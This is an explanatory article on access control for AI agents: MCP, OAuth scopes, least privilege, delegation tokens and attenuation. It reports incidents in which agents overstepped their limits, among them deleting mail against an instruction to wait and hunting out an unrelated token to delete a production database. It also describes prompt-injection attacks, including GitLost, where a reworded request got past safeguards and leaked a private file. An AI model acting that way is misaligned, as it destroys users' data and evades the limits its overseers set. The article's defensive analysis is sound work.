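# Permissions for AI agents that carry out delegated work

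## What it means to give an agent permission to act

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task for someone. An agent that answers mail, searches files or changes records needs access to the systems involved, which an employee or her company has to provide. Agent permissions are the rules that determine which mailbox and files the agent can use, which changes it can make, how long its access lasts, and when a person must approve an action first. They should give the agent enough access to finish its task, but not so much that it can do damage nobody asked for. Agent permissions are part of access control, a branch of computer security that developed around the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, and most of the terms used to describe them come from that field.

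In a hypothetical example, a customer writes to an account manager to ask about a product. The manager asks her agent to answer the enquiry, attach the brochure and log the reply in the customer database. The agent can access her mailbox, the company's shared drive, the database and the web.

### From a task to a series of tool calls

A language model alone only produces text. A program around the model gives it the task and a list of available tools. When the model's output names a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's next input, and this repeats until the task is done. Each request to run a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as a recipient or a file path. For the customer's enquiry, the agent might search the mailbox for the message, open it, find the brochure on the shared drive, look up the customer's record, send the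 reply with the brochure attached, and add a note to the record. The account manager specified none of these six calls. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps, which the user carries out one by one. The user then relies on her own access and judgement at every step.

Many agents find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client, which is the agent's side of the connection, requests a list of tools from a server and gets back their names, descriptions and expected arguments. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result. In the specification's example, the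 client calls a tool named `get_weather` with one argument, the location New York.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the context and the user's prompt. The specification requires servers to implement proper access controls. It also states that a person "should" always be able to deny a call, but "should" in a standard allows exceptions. MCP thus specifies how calls are sent, while the people who run the client and server decide whether a call may go ahead.

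Before an agent's call to a service can succeed, someone must have given the agent access, deliberately or not. A mail service, for example, opens an account manager's mailbox to an agent because the request carries a credential, a piece of data that the service recognises as proof of access. That credential exists because the account manager clicked through a consent screen or an administrator set up the connection, perhaps months earlier and with a different task in mind.

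### Permissions, grants, approvals and standing rules

A permission is a rule that a stated agent may perform a stated action on a stated resource, possibly under conditions. The idea is old. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, with permission to read as distinct from permission to write. It is convenient to write a permission as a tuple, an ordered list with four places: (who, action, resource, conditions). With hindsight, the account manager's task needs roughly these:

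| Who | Action | Resource | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | read | the customer's message and its thread | until the task ends |
| The agent | read | the brochure on the shared drive | until the task ends |
| The agent | read | this customer's record | until the task ends |
| The agent | send | mail from the account manager's address | only to the customer who wrote, with only the brochure attached |
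| The agent | add a note | this customer's record | once |

An agent's grant is the set of permissions it holds for a task or a period. Each call is checked mechanically against the grant. It passes if the grant contains a tuple that names this agent and this action, whose resource includes the one in the call, and whose conditions hold at that moment. If no tuple matches, the call fails. This default follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's rules, to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion. They reasoned that when someone forgets to list a permission, a legitimate request fails and somebody soon complains, but when someone forgets to list a prohibition, the system allows the access and the mistake may go unnoticed in normal use.

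Working systems store the same content in slightly different shapes. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, build on relation-based access control, which records triples of an object, a relation and a subject, such as (brochure, viewer, agent). To decide a request, the system computes Users(*o*, ℓ), the set of everyone who stands in relation ℓ to object *o*, whether directly or by way of a group or a parent folder, and then tests whether the requester *u* belongs to it:

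Check(*u*, ℓ, *o*) is true exactly when *u* ∈ Users(*o*, ℓ).

Conditions apply to individual triples and determine whether each one is in effect at the time of the check. In Ibrahim and Li's example, an employee lets a mail agent read her mailbox only while the agent is operating inside the corporate network.

In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat a grant as a delegation of part of the user's own authority, within limits that the organisation sets. The account manager cannot pass on access she lacks, and her employer may forbid her to pass on some of the access she has. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it is permitted to do. For example, the account manager's agent has a web tool on its list, but nothing in the table above permits it to use that tool for this task.

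A person can also decide when the agent attempts an action. An approval is an explicit yes to that one action. A standing rule is a decision made in advance (allow, ask or never) that covers all later actions of one kind. Some agent systems have copied the "Always", "Once" and "Never" buttons used on phones, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems. Pressing "Once" gives an approval, while "Always" and "Never" create standing rules that will apply even to messages and files the person has not yet seen.

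Most office software offers OAuth scopes, which are coarser than the permissions in the table. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on her behalf without giving it her password. Once she consents, an authorisation server issues a token, which the application presents to the service that holds her data. A scope is a named level of access written into the token, such as "read mail", or `files:read` in an example from the MCP specification. As a tuple, a typical scope names the application, one kind of action, everything of one type that the user can reach, and an expiry time. It can't restrict access to "this customer's thread". Under both the earlier specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the current one (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers should state which scopes a request needs, and clients should ask for no more. This helps only if the service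 has defined sufficiently narrow scopes.

### The compromised agent and the mistaken agent

Permissions have to limit the damage from two kinds of failure. In the first, called prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. Suppose the customer's enquiry ends with a line asking for the three most recent contracts on the shared drive, in white type that the account manager does not see. The model processes that line along with the rest of the enquiry.

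In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to eliminate. SQL injection is an older attack in which a web visitor types database commands into a form field. Programmers can stop it because a database handles commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart whatever the visitor types. A language model doesn't make this distinction. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by marking outside text as data. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can reword without limit. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that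 SQL injection can be.

A mistaken agent misreads its task or its material without an attacker's involvement. For example, it might attach the internal price list because the file name contains the word "brochure", or log the reply under another customer with a similar name. Either kind of agent can commit overreach, an action beyond what the assigned task called for.

Researchers often treat the two failures as one. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems and found that six define no threat model, while ten guard against a benign but fallible agent, subject to prompt injection, hallucination (invented output) or both. Ibrahim and Li explain that the two failures can be treated alike because in both cases the agent acted with privileges that no one had sufficiently constrained. A rule that the agent may attach only the brochure stops it from attaching either the contracts or the price list,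 and whoever writes the rule doesn't need to know which failure it will prevent.

Mistakes and attacks still differ in how much harm they are likely to do under a loose grant. An agent makes mistakes where names are similar or instructions are vague, so most of its excess access may go unused for years. An attacker looks for the most valuable thing the grant allows, and can try again with new wording. David C proposes a suitably pessimistic measure for attacks, which is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the account manager, this means imagining the customer, or anyone else who can email her, at her desk with the shared drive open.

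Permissions don't catch errors in how an agent carries out an action that the task requires. For example, every tuple in the table still matches if the agent quotes the wrong price to the right customer.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew long before language models that a program could misuse its access on an outsider's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating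 system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the day the staff added the licence, which made the compiler's correct code wrong. No single line was faulty, and the user did not need to break into anything. From then on, the compiler drew authority from both the company and whoever was running the program, and it could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. A trusted program that someone induces to use its access for the wrong party is therefore called a confused deputy. Checking file names would not have worked, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one.

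Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Users would pass the compiler a ticket for their output file instead of the file's name. A user with no ticket for the billing file could not have the compiler write to it.

The account manager's agent is in a similar position, because the customer cannot open the shared drive but can send text to a program that can. David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, though one in which the language model is "inherently confusable". Hardy's compiler could keep its two authorities apart once each came with its own ticket. If the agent had separate tickets for the brochure and the contracts, a model that had just processed the customer's text would still choose which one to use.

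David C quotes a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Taken literally, this would end the account manager's task at the second call, because once the agent had opened the email, it would have only the customer's access, which includes neither the drive nor the database. The rule is a sound warning about what the email can do, but an agent that has to act on outside mail needs a more selective limit.

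### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the general principle for setting such limits: every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted above all to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle suits agents that make mistakes as well as agents that are compromised. It also shortens any later investigation, since fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. Designers can make an over-grant, which gives a task a permission it does not need, such as web access for the account manager's agent, or an under-grant, which withholds a permission the task does need. If that agent cannot add a note, for example, it sends the reply but leaves no record of it in the database.

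Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't prevent the confusion. If Tymshare's compiler had been allowed to write only to its statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output and destroyed that instead, and Hardy notes that this file needs protecting too. Similarly, an agent that may read only one thread and write to only one customer can still put something from the thread into its reply that the account manager would have left out.

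### Why agents strain older access control

Granting only the privileges a job needs requires knowing what those are. For conventional software, a programmer can find out by reading the sequence of operations in the code, but an agent works out its sequence while running. Zhou and Zhang point out that users usually state a goal, that different routes to the same goal use different resources, and that permission for one route does not necessarily cover another. In their example, an agent preparing a report might process records locally or send them to a hosted service, which would disclose them to another party. Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth tokens are poorly suited to this situation because their contents are fixed once issued, and an agent can come up with actions that nobody anticipated when defining the scopes.

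The table of five permissions has the same weakness. It names "the brochure", but at the start the agent doesn't yet know which file that is. It must search for the file, and a search of the shared drive can bring up the contracts too. Zhou and Zhang say the grant must be wide enough for useful discovery but still limit what the agent can do with what it finds.

Untrusted text creates a further problem that shutting out outsiders does not solve, because the agent is supposed to use the customer's email to decide which brochure to attach and what the reply should cover. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between informing a decision and authorising it. The email can supply the question, and a trusted directory can supply the right address, but neither can authorise the agent to disclose a contract. If an access check receives only the agent's request to read a file, it has no record of whose words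 prompted that request.

An agent can also act much faster than an employee. Access rules for employees have always been loose, and companies have tolerated this partly because employees are restrained in other ways. Saltzer and Schroeder listed contracts among the protections that lie outside the computer. The account manager may be able to open ten thousand files, but she opens a few dozen a week, knows roughly what is in them and would lose her job for mailing them to a stranger. Her agent has the same access but no contract, and it can make its next call as soon as the last result arrives. The MCP specification recommends showing her the inputs, but if she inspects each call before it runs, the agent can work only as fast as she reads. She may also approve calls without checking them carefully. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research on ordinary software in which users, overwhelmed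 by permission prompts, often granted more than they should have.

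## What agents have done with more access than the task needed

The public record of agents misusing their access is short and uneven. Most accounts come from the person who lost the data, a company defending its product, or a security firm that sells protection. Less conspicuous errors, such as changing the wrong customer record, rarely make the news. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often agents fail, but several are detailed enough to identify what access the agent had and which part of it allowed the damage.

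The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, calls the general problem excessive agency. Its 2025 list for language-model applications gives three causes. An agent may have too many functions, meaning tools its job doesn't require. It may have too much permission, so that a tool it needs can reach more data or systems than the job involves. Or it may have too much autonomy, so that it can take a high-impact action without anyone confirming it. OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises incoming mail through a tool that can also send mail. Its developers could switch to a tool that can only read mail, keep the tool but give it a read-only credential, or require the user to press "send".

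### Agents that made mistakes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was running on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). It deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots she posted of the instant messages in which she ordered it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

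The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but her real inbox was larger. In *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent*, Barrientos attributes the failure to compaction, in which the program around the model shortens a long history to fit the model's input. The shortened history left out the instruction to wait.

The agent only needed to read mail to suggest deletions. If it had held a read-only credential, the mail service would have refused every deletion, whether or not the agent retained the instruction. But Yue presumably also wanted the agent to carry out the deletions she approved, which a read-only credential would not have allowed. For that, she would have needed a check outside the model that blocked each deletion until she approved it. Letting the agent move messages to the bin but not empty it would not have prevented the mistake, but would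 have made it easy to undo.

The second case, in April 2026, involved Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, had given it a routine task in its staging environment, where developers test changes before they reach customers. The agent hit a credential mismatch and, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. To do so, it searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote afterwards that a single call deleted the database and all the volume's backups in nine seconds.

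PocketOS's staff had left the token where the agent could read it and hadn't realised what it allowed, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. Even a carefully written list of the agent's tools would not have included the token. In practice, the agent had access to every working credential in every file it could open, and it went looking for more access when what it had did not work.

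A token that worked only in staging or could not delete volumes would have prevented the deletion. Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, and issued tokens that worked across environments. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on permission prompts, reports that the agent's standing instructions had explicitly prohibited destructive operations.

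Some of the evidence for this is weak. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced what he calls a written confession listing the rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its actions is itself generated text, and The Verge advises caution about details that come from it. PocketOS eventually got its data back, so the lasting harm was the disruption, which Crane puts at about 30 hours.

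In the third case, Amazon disputes that its agent was to blame. In December 2025, customers in one of Amazon's two mainland China cloud regions lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage by choosing to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026).

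Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company says someone had misconfigured a role, which in Amazon's cloud is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It also says that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and brought no customer enquiries, and it denies the newspaper's claim of a second incident. Gizmodo replied that an AI agent had made the error, even if a person could have made the same one.

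Both sides agree about the access Kiro had but disagree about what to blame for the outage. By Amazon's account, a correctly configured role would have prevented it, but Amazon has not shown that an engineer with the same role would have chosen to delete a running environment. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports a company spokesperson as saying that Kiro requests authorization by default. If so, someone either approved the deletion or had turned that default off. Amazon's statement doesn't specify which, or describe what the engineer had asked Kiro to do. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so it did not rely only on fixing the role.

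### Agents that outsiders steered

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, some public and some private. Its Agentic Workflows feature, which it began previewing in February 2026, lets an AI agent respond to events in a repository. In July 2026, the security firm Noma published GitLost, an attack on this feature.

In Noma's workflow, when someone assigned an issue (a post reporting a problem or asking for a change), the agent was to read it and reply with a comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. No person reviewed its replies. In a public repository, the researchers posted an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive but also asked about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched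 the file and put its contents in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub's safeguards had refused the same request when it was made on its own, but a small change of wording got past them.

No company lost anything, since Noma used its own repositories and the private file was a test document. Critics also denied that GitHub had a vulnerability. The workflow's declared permissions let it read only its own repository, and the only change it could make was to add a comment. It reached the private repository through a separate token, which the researchers had created and given a wider scope. MCP.Directory's *GitLost*, which examined the published configuration, accepts this but points out that any demonstration has to set up the condition it demonstrates. It suggests that some real organisations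 have made the same choice, because one broad token is more convenient than many narrow ones. That is a plausible guess, but the demonstration can't show how common such tokens are.

A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, however the attacker worded the issue, but it would also have made the agent less useful to a team that wants replies to draw on private code. For such a team, more depends on the other half of Noma's advice, which InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) summarises as limiting what the agent can disclose publicly. The token in Noma's test was already read-only, but the agent could still leak what it read because it could also publish. GitHub had neither changed its code nor added Noma's proposed warning to the documentation when The Next Web covered the attack in *‘GitLost’: researchers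 tricked GitHub’s AI agent into leaking private repos*.

The attack on Instagram affected 20,225 people; it began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to a filing that Gizmodo reported. Meta had an AI-assisted support tool that could have a password reset link sent to people locked out of their accounts. Attackers used it to have links for other people's accounts sent to addresses they controlled. They briefly defaced the account of the Obama White House, among others. An attacker who got in could also read direct messages and reach linked accounts, according to This Week in Security, which cited the same filing. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were safe.

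Accounts of the cause differ. In June, Krebs on Security (2026) described a video, released by the attackers, in which someone tells the support bot to link a new email address to an account and the bot complies. A researcher quoted there compared this to talking a human support worker into breaking the rules. But Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool "worked properly" and that a separate piece of code had failed to check that the address matched the one on the account.

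Both can be true. The bot may have passed on a request it had no way to judge, and the code that should have rejected the request let it through. If Meta is right, a plain web form connected to the same code would have had the same flaw.

### What finer permissions would have changed

The table sorts the five cases by OWASP's three sources. The placements are judgements, because the categories overlap.

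| Case | Too many functions | Too much permission | Too much autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | It could delete, though the task was to suggest | | Nothing outside the model made it wait |
| PocketOS | | The token reached production and could delete volumes | Railway asked for no confirmation |
| Kiro | | The role was wider than intended | The usual two-person sign-off did not prevent the deletion |
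| GitHub workflow | | The token reached private repositories | The agent's comment went public without review |
| Instagram | | | No person checked a change of control over an account |

Every case has an entry under autonomy, but this is less informative than it looks, because almost any harmful action seems in hindsight like one a person should have checked. The same applies to an earlier incident that Li and colleagues mention, in which Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly deleted a user's entire drive in 2025 while in a mode that approves actions automatically. An approval prompt might have let the user stop the deletion. But letting the tool change files only in the project's folder would have protected the rest of the drive even if the user had turned prompts off or clicked through them.

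Finer permissions would not have prevented the Instagram takeovers. Sending reset links was the tool's job, so Meta could not have removed that function. The right permission would have allowed the tool to send links only to an address already on the account. Meta says it intended that rule, but its code failed to apply it. Even a working version would shut out users who have lost access to their old address, and they would need to prove who they are in some other way.

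In the PocketOS case, someone would have had to narrow the agent's own permissions and also either narrow the token's permissions or keep the token out of the files the agent could read. In the OpenClaw case, a finer-grained permission would have stopped the agent from deleting mail before Yue agreed, but it would not have helped the agent identify which messages she wanted to keep.

In four of the five cases, someone believed a limit was in place. Yue had told her agent to wait, PocketOS misjudged what its token could do, Amazon had given a role more access than it meant to, and Meta thought its software was checking addresses. Only Noma's researchers set up the excess access on purpose. A company that writes more detailed rules also has more rules to get wrong, so it gains little unless it tests what each credential can do. PocketOS could have learned what its token allowed beforehand by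 trying it on a volume that held nothing of value.

### How much access lies unused

An agent that works through an employee's account starts with all her access, most of which she may never use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million users of business applications, who together held 3.6 billion permissions and used less than 4% of them over 90 days. More than a third of the users held permissions that could cause irreversible damage. Oso sells authorization software, including a product for narrowing what agents can do, and seems to have taken the data from its own customers. The result supports its sales pitch, so the exact percentage needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

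The 96% figure also depends on what counts as a permission. Oso treats one action on one type of resource as a single permission, however many records it covers. In its example, a sales manager holds eight permissions, one of which lets her view all 500 deals. Over 90 days she views 15 deals and edits 3, which Oso counts as using two of her eight permissions, or 25%. The report measures access to individual records separately, as "resource access", and the 15 deals she viewed are 3% of the 500.

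Other features of the count could make the excess look larger than it is. A 90-day period can miss work that is done once a year, and permission to restore a backup can be essential even if nobody uses it for years. Oso also counts software services and AI agents as "users", so the 96% does not describe employees alone, although the report's opening lines suggest that it does.

Oso argues that unused access is more dangerous when an agent has it, because agents routinely try every capability available to them, while most people don't know which permissions they have. Oso offers no measurements to support this. The PocketOS agent's search for a token fits the claim, but the OpenClaw agent did its damage with a function that Yue knew it had. Oso also cites a finding by CyberArk, another security vendor, that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged access controls to AI agents as to people,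 though agents and people under the same controls may still have different permissions.

A company can't simply withdraw the unused 96%. It granted wide access to avoid blocking people's work, as Oso acknowledges, and nobody could predict which part each person would need.

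## Issuing, narrowing and withdrawing the agent's credentials

An employee with wide access doesn't have to give her agent all of it. How much the agent gets depends first on whose authority it uses when it calls a service. It can act as the employee, under its own account, or under its own name on her behalf.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Security engineers call the first option impersonation. The agent presents the account manager's password, login cookie or token, and the service treats the request as hers. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines impersonation as making the agent indistinguishable from the person within the rights the token covers. This option is the easiest to build because any service that works for the account manager also works for her agent. However, a compromised agent can do whatever her credential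 allows. The issuer of a token can restrict it to certain actions or a short period, but an ordinary login opens the whole mailbox and shared drive. The service's log shows her name whether she or the agent opened a file. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, criticises OpenAI's browser-using agent Operator for storing users' logins as cookies, because users then have trouble revoking its access, limiting it or checking afterwards what it did.

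A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. When an agent uses one, the log records that the agent acted, and an administrator can close the account without locking anyone out. But one account often serves everyone who uses the agent, so its access tends to grow until it covers what any of them might need. A trainee who cannot open the contracts could ask the agent to fetch them. The agent would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and the log wouldn't record who asked. Service accounts suit jobs that no particular employee requested, such as a nightly clean-up of duplicate records.

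Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both the agent and the person it represents, so the service can apply rules to the pair and log both names. But delegation does not by itself reduce the possible damage. If the account manager delegates everything she can do, a compromised agent can do as much harm as one with her password. Ibrahim and Li want agents to have a distinct identity and to work only with a user's delegation. The software company Red Hat built a demonstration along these lines that refuses any agent request without a user behind it, so the nightly clean-up could not run there unless somebody delegated it.

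### The intersection rule

With two identities to consider, the service needs a rule for combining their access:

Effective access = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

*U* is the set of the user's permissions, *A* is the set of permissions the company allows this agent to use for anyone, and *T* is the set of permissions someone granted for the current task. The intersection *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* contains only the permissions that appear in all three sets.

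Red Hat's demonstration uses the first two sets. A user called Bob may open finance and administration documents, and a summarising agent may open finance and engineering documents, so Bob can open only finance and public documents through the agent. He can open three of the five sample documents himself but only two through the agent. Another agent may open documents from every department, but it still can't show Bob the personnel files.

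In the account manager's example, suppose the company has set up one mail agent for the whole sales department. The agent may read any customer's record but may not delete records. Suppose also that whoever prepared the grant for the task mistakenly included a colleague's customer.

| Permission | User (*U*) | Agent (*A*) | Task (*T*) | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's thread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
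| Read the brochure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a note to this customer's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the contracts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delete this customer's record | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read the colleague's customer's record | No | Yes | Yes, by mistake | No |

If the customer's email contains a hidden request for the contracts, only the task's grant blocks it. With only Red Hat's two sets, the agent could open the contracts. Conditions combine in the same way. The account manager may write to anyone, the agent may write to existing customers, and the task allows mail only to the customer who wrote, so the agent may write only to that customer.

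Because the rule can only remove access, one set that is too narrow is enough to block the work, even if the other two are well chosen.

### Recording both identities and a single action

A service that applies this rule has to know who both parties are. Jones and colleagues' standard lets an authorization server put that information into one token. For the account manager, the exchange runs as follows:

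1. She signs in, and the program that runs the agent receives a token that identifies her, the subject token. The program also holds an actor token, which identifies the agent.
2. The program sends both tokens to the authorization server, along with the service it wants to call (the shared drive) and the scope it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. Her token may include a `may_act` field, which identifies the agent as a party allowed to act for her.
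4. The server issues a new token for the drive and sets its expiry time.
5. The program presents the new token to the drive with each request.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "account.manager@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-agent" },
  "aud": "https://drive.example.com",
  "exp": 1791366300
}
```

The `sub` field at the top identifies the person, `act` identifies the agent, `aud` identifies the service that should accept the token, and `exp` gives the token's expiry time.

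The standard makes the actor token optional. If the program leaves it out, the server cannot record a delegation, and the result is impersonation. A vendor can therefore support RFC 8693 and still have logs that don't distinguish the agent from the employee. Companies can also put the identities in the wrong fields. Red Hat cites RFC 8693 for its tokens, but its examples put the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`. A drive that followed the standard would interpret such a token as a person acting for an agent.

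The scope in step 2 may still be as broad as "read files". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), provide a more precise alternative. A scope can express read access to someone's profile, they explain, but not a transfer of 45 euros to one particular merchant. Their standard adds a structured field, `authorization_details`, in which the program describes the access it wants. A request for the brochure could contain this entry:

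```json
{
  "type": "drive_file",
  "locations": ["https://drive.example.com"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "brochure.pdf"
}
```

This, together with the two identities, nearly matches the tuple of who, action, resource and conditions. The authorization server must reject any unrecognised type or field, and it prompts the user to consent to the specific request.

An entry requests every combination of the values it lists. If it lists "read" and "write" as actions and "mail" and "customer records" as types of data, it requests all four combinations, including permission to rewrite mail. A program that only needs to read mail and write to customer records has to send two entries. Token exchange can also request too much access, because a request that lists several services and several scopes asks for every scope at every service.

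Neither standard helps if the service cannot apply the detail. The drive's supplier has to define a type such as `drive_file` and write code that compares the identifier with the file requested. Until it does, the account manager's company can only give the agent the general "read files" permission.

### What MCP, the IETF and NIST have added

The current MCP rules build on OAuth and mainly restrict where a token works. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but a client that uses it must state which server the token is for. That server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass tokens on to other services. A dishonest server therefore can't use the account manager's token at her mail provider, as long as the provider also checks which service the token was issued for. These rules don't cover tools that run on the agent's machine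 and exchange text directly with the agent. Such tools take credentials from their environment, where an agent with enough access to the machine might find them, much as happened at PocketOS.

MCP also lets an agent ask for more access partway through a task. If its token lacks a scope, the server refuses the call and lists the scopes the call needs. The client then requests a new token covering those scopes plus everything it requested before. This saves the user from authorising the same access repeatedly, but access accumulates. In *MCP* (2026), WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a scope its user granted three hours earlier. MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm she is still there before such a call.

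An official MCP extension moves some of this control to the employer. According to Descope, another login vendor, it lets the company's identity provider (the system employees sign in through) decide which clients can reach which servers for which users. Administrators can then set and withdraw access in one place. Employees no longer see individual consent screens, so they have one less chance to learn what their agents can reach.

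The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the RFCs, also has drafts under discussion. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that no consistent profile governs how the existing `act` field is used across different kinds of token. The accompanying argument, *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, describes services that guess at a delegation from context or from which application made the request. The draft would standardise the field and add a way to classify the actor. It is one person's proposal, and its first version expires on 1 November 2026.

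South and colleagues propose a larger change, in which the user would sign a delegation token that refers to her own identity token and to a separate one describing the agent. The delegation token would include either its expiry time or a location where a service can check whether it has been revoked, and could include an address for audit records. They concede that this would require repeated sign-ins and concentrate private information with identity providers, but argue that an imperfect system would still be an improvement. The privacy objection is weaker for a company that already runs its employees' logins than for consumers.

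In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments on a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It received more than 600 responses. According to the Japanese trade article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, published by @IT, NIST warned in August against sharing users' credentials with agents and against long-lived keys, and listed Rich Authorization Requests among the tools for limiting access more finely.

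NIST followed with ten design principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and its demonstrations of working systems are still to come.

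### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the account manager's agent asks a second agent to summarise the brochure for the reply. If *G*₁ is the first agent's grant and *G*₂ the second's, then *G*₂ must be a subset of *G*₁:

*G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁

The second agent may get permission to read the brochure and nothing else. The rule also covers conditions, so the second grant cannot last longer or allow more recipients than the first. Ibrahim and Li call this narrowing attenuation, an established term. Without it, a compromised mail agent without access to the contracts could recruit a helper that had it.

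*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), adds a reason that applies even without an attacker. Current models tend to comply with any request that does not trigger a firm safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can spread as work passes from agent A to B to C, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router". The researchers want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to check. They reason from studies of human organisations, which leaves open whether agents can be relied on to object. A narrow second grant limits the harm when they don't. The paper also calls for stricter limits on irreversible steps, such as sending an external email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. The account manager's agent could follow this by handing over the drafting and keeping the permission to send.

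The authorization server has to apply the subset rule when it issues the second agent's token. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier agents in the chain, but the receiving service must base its decision on the person and the current agent, and treat the earlier ones as information only. If the server issues too broad a token, the standard gives the service no basis for correcting it. Red Hat's demonstration instead intersects the permissions of everyone in the chain at the moment of access. This catches earlier mistakes, but every service involved has to depart from the standard in the same way.

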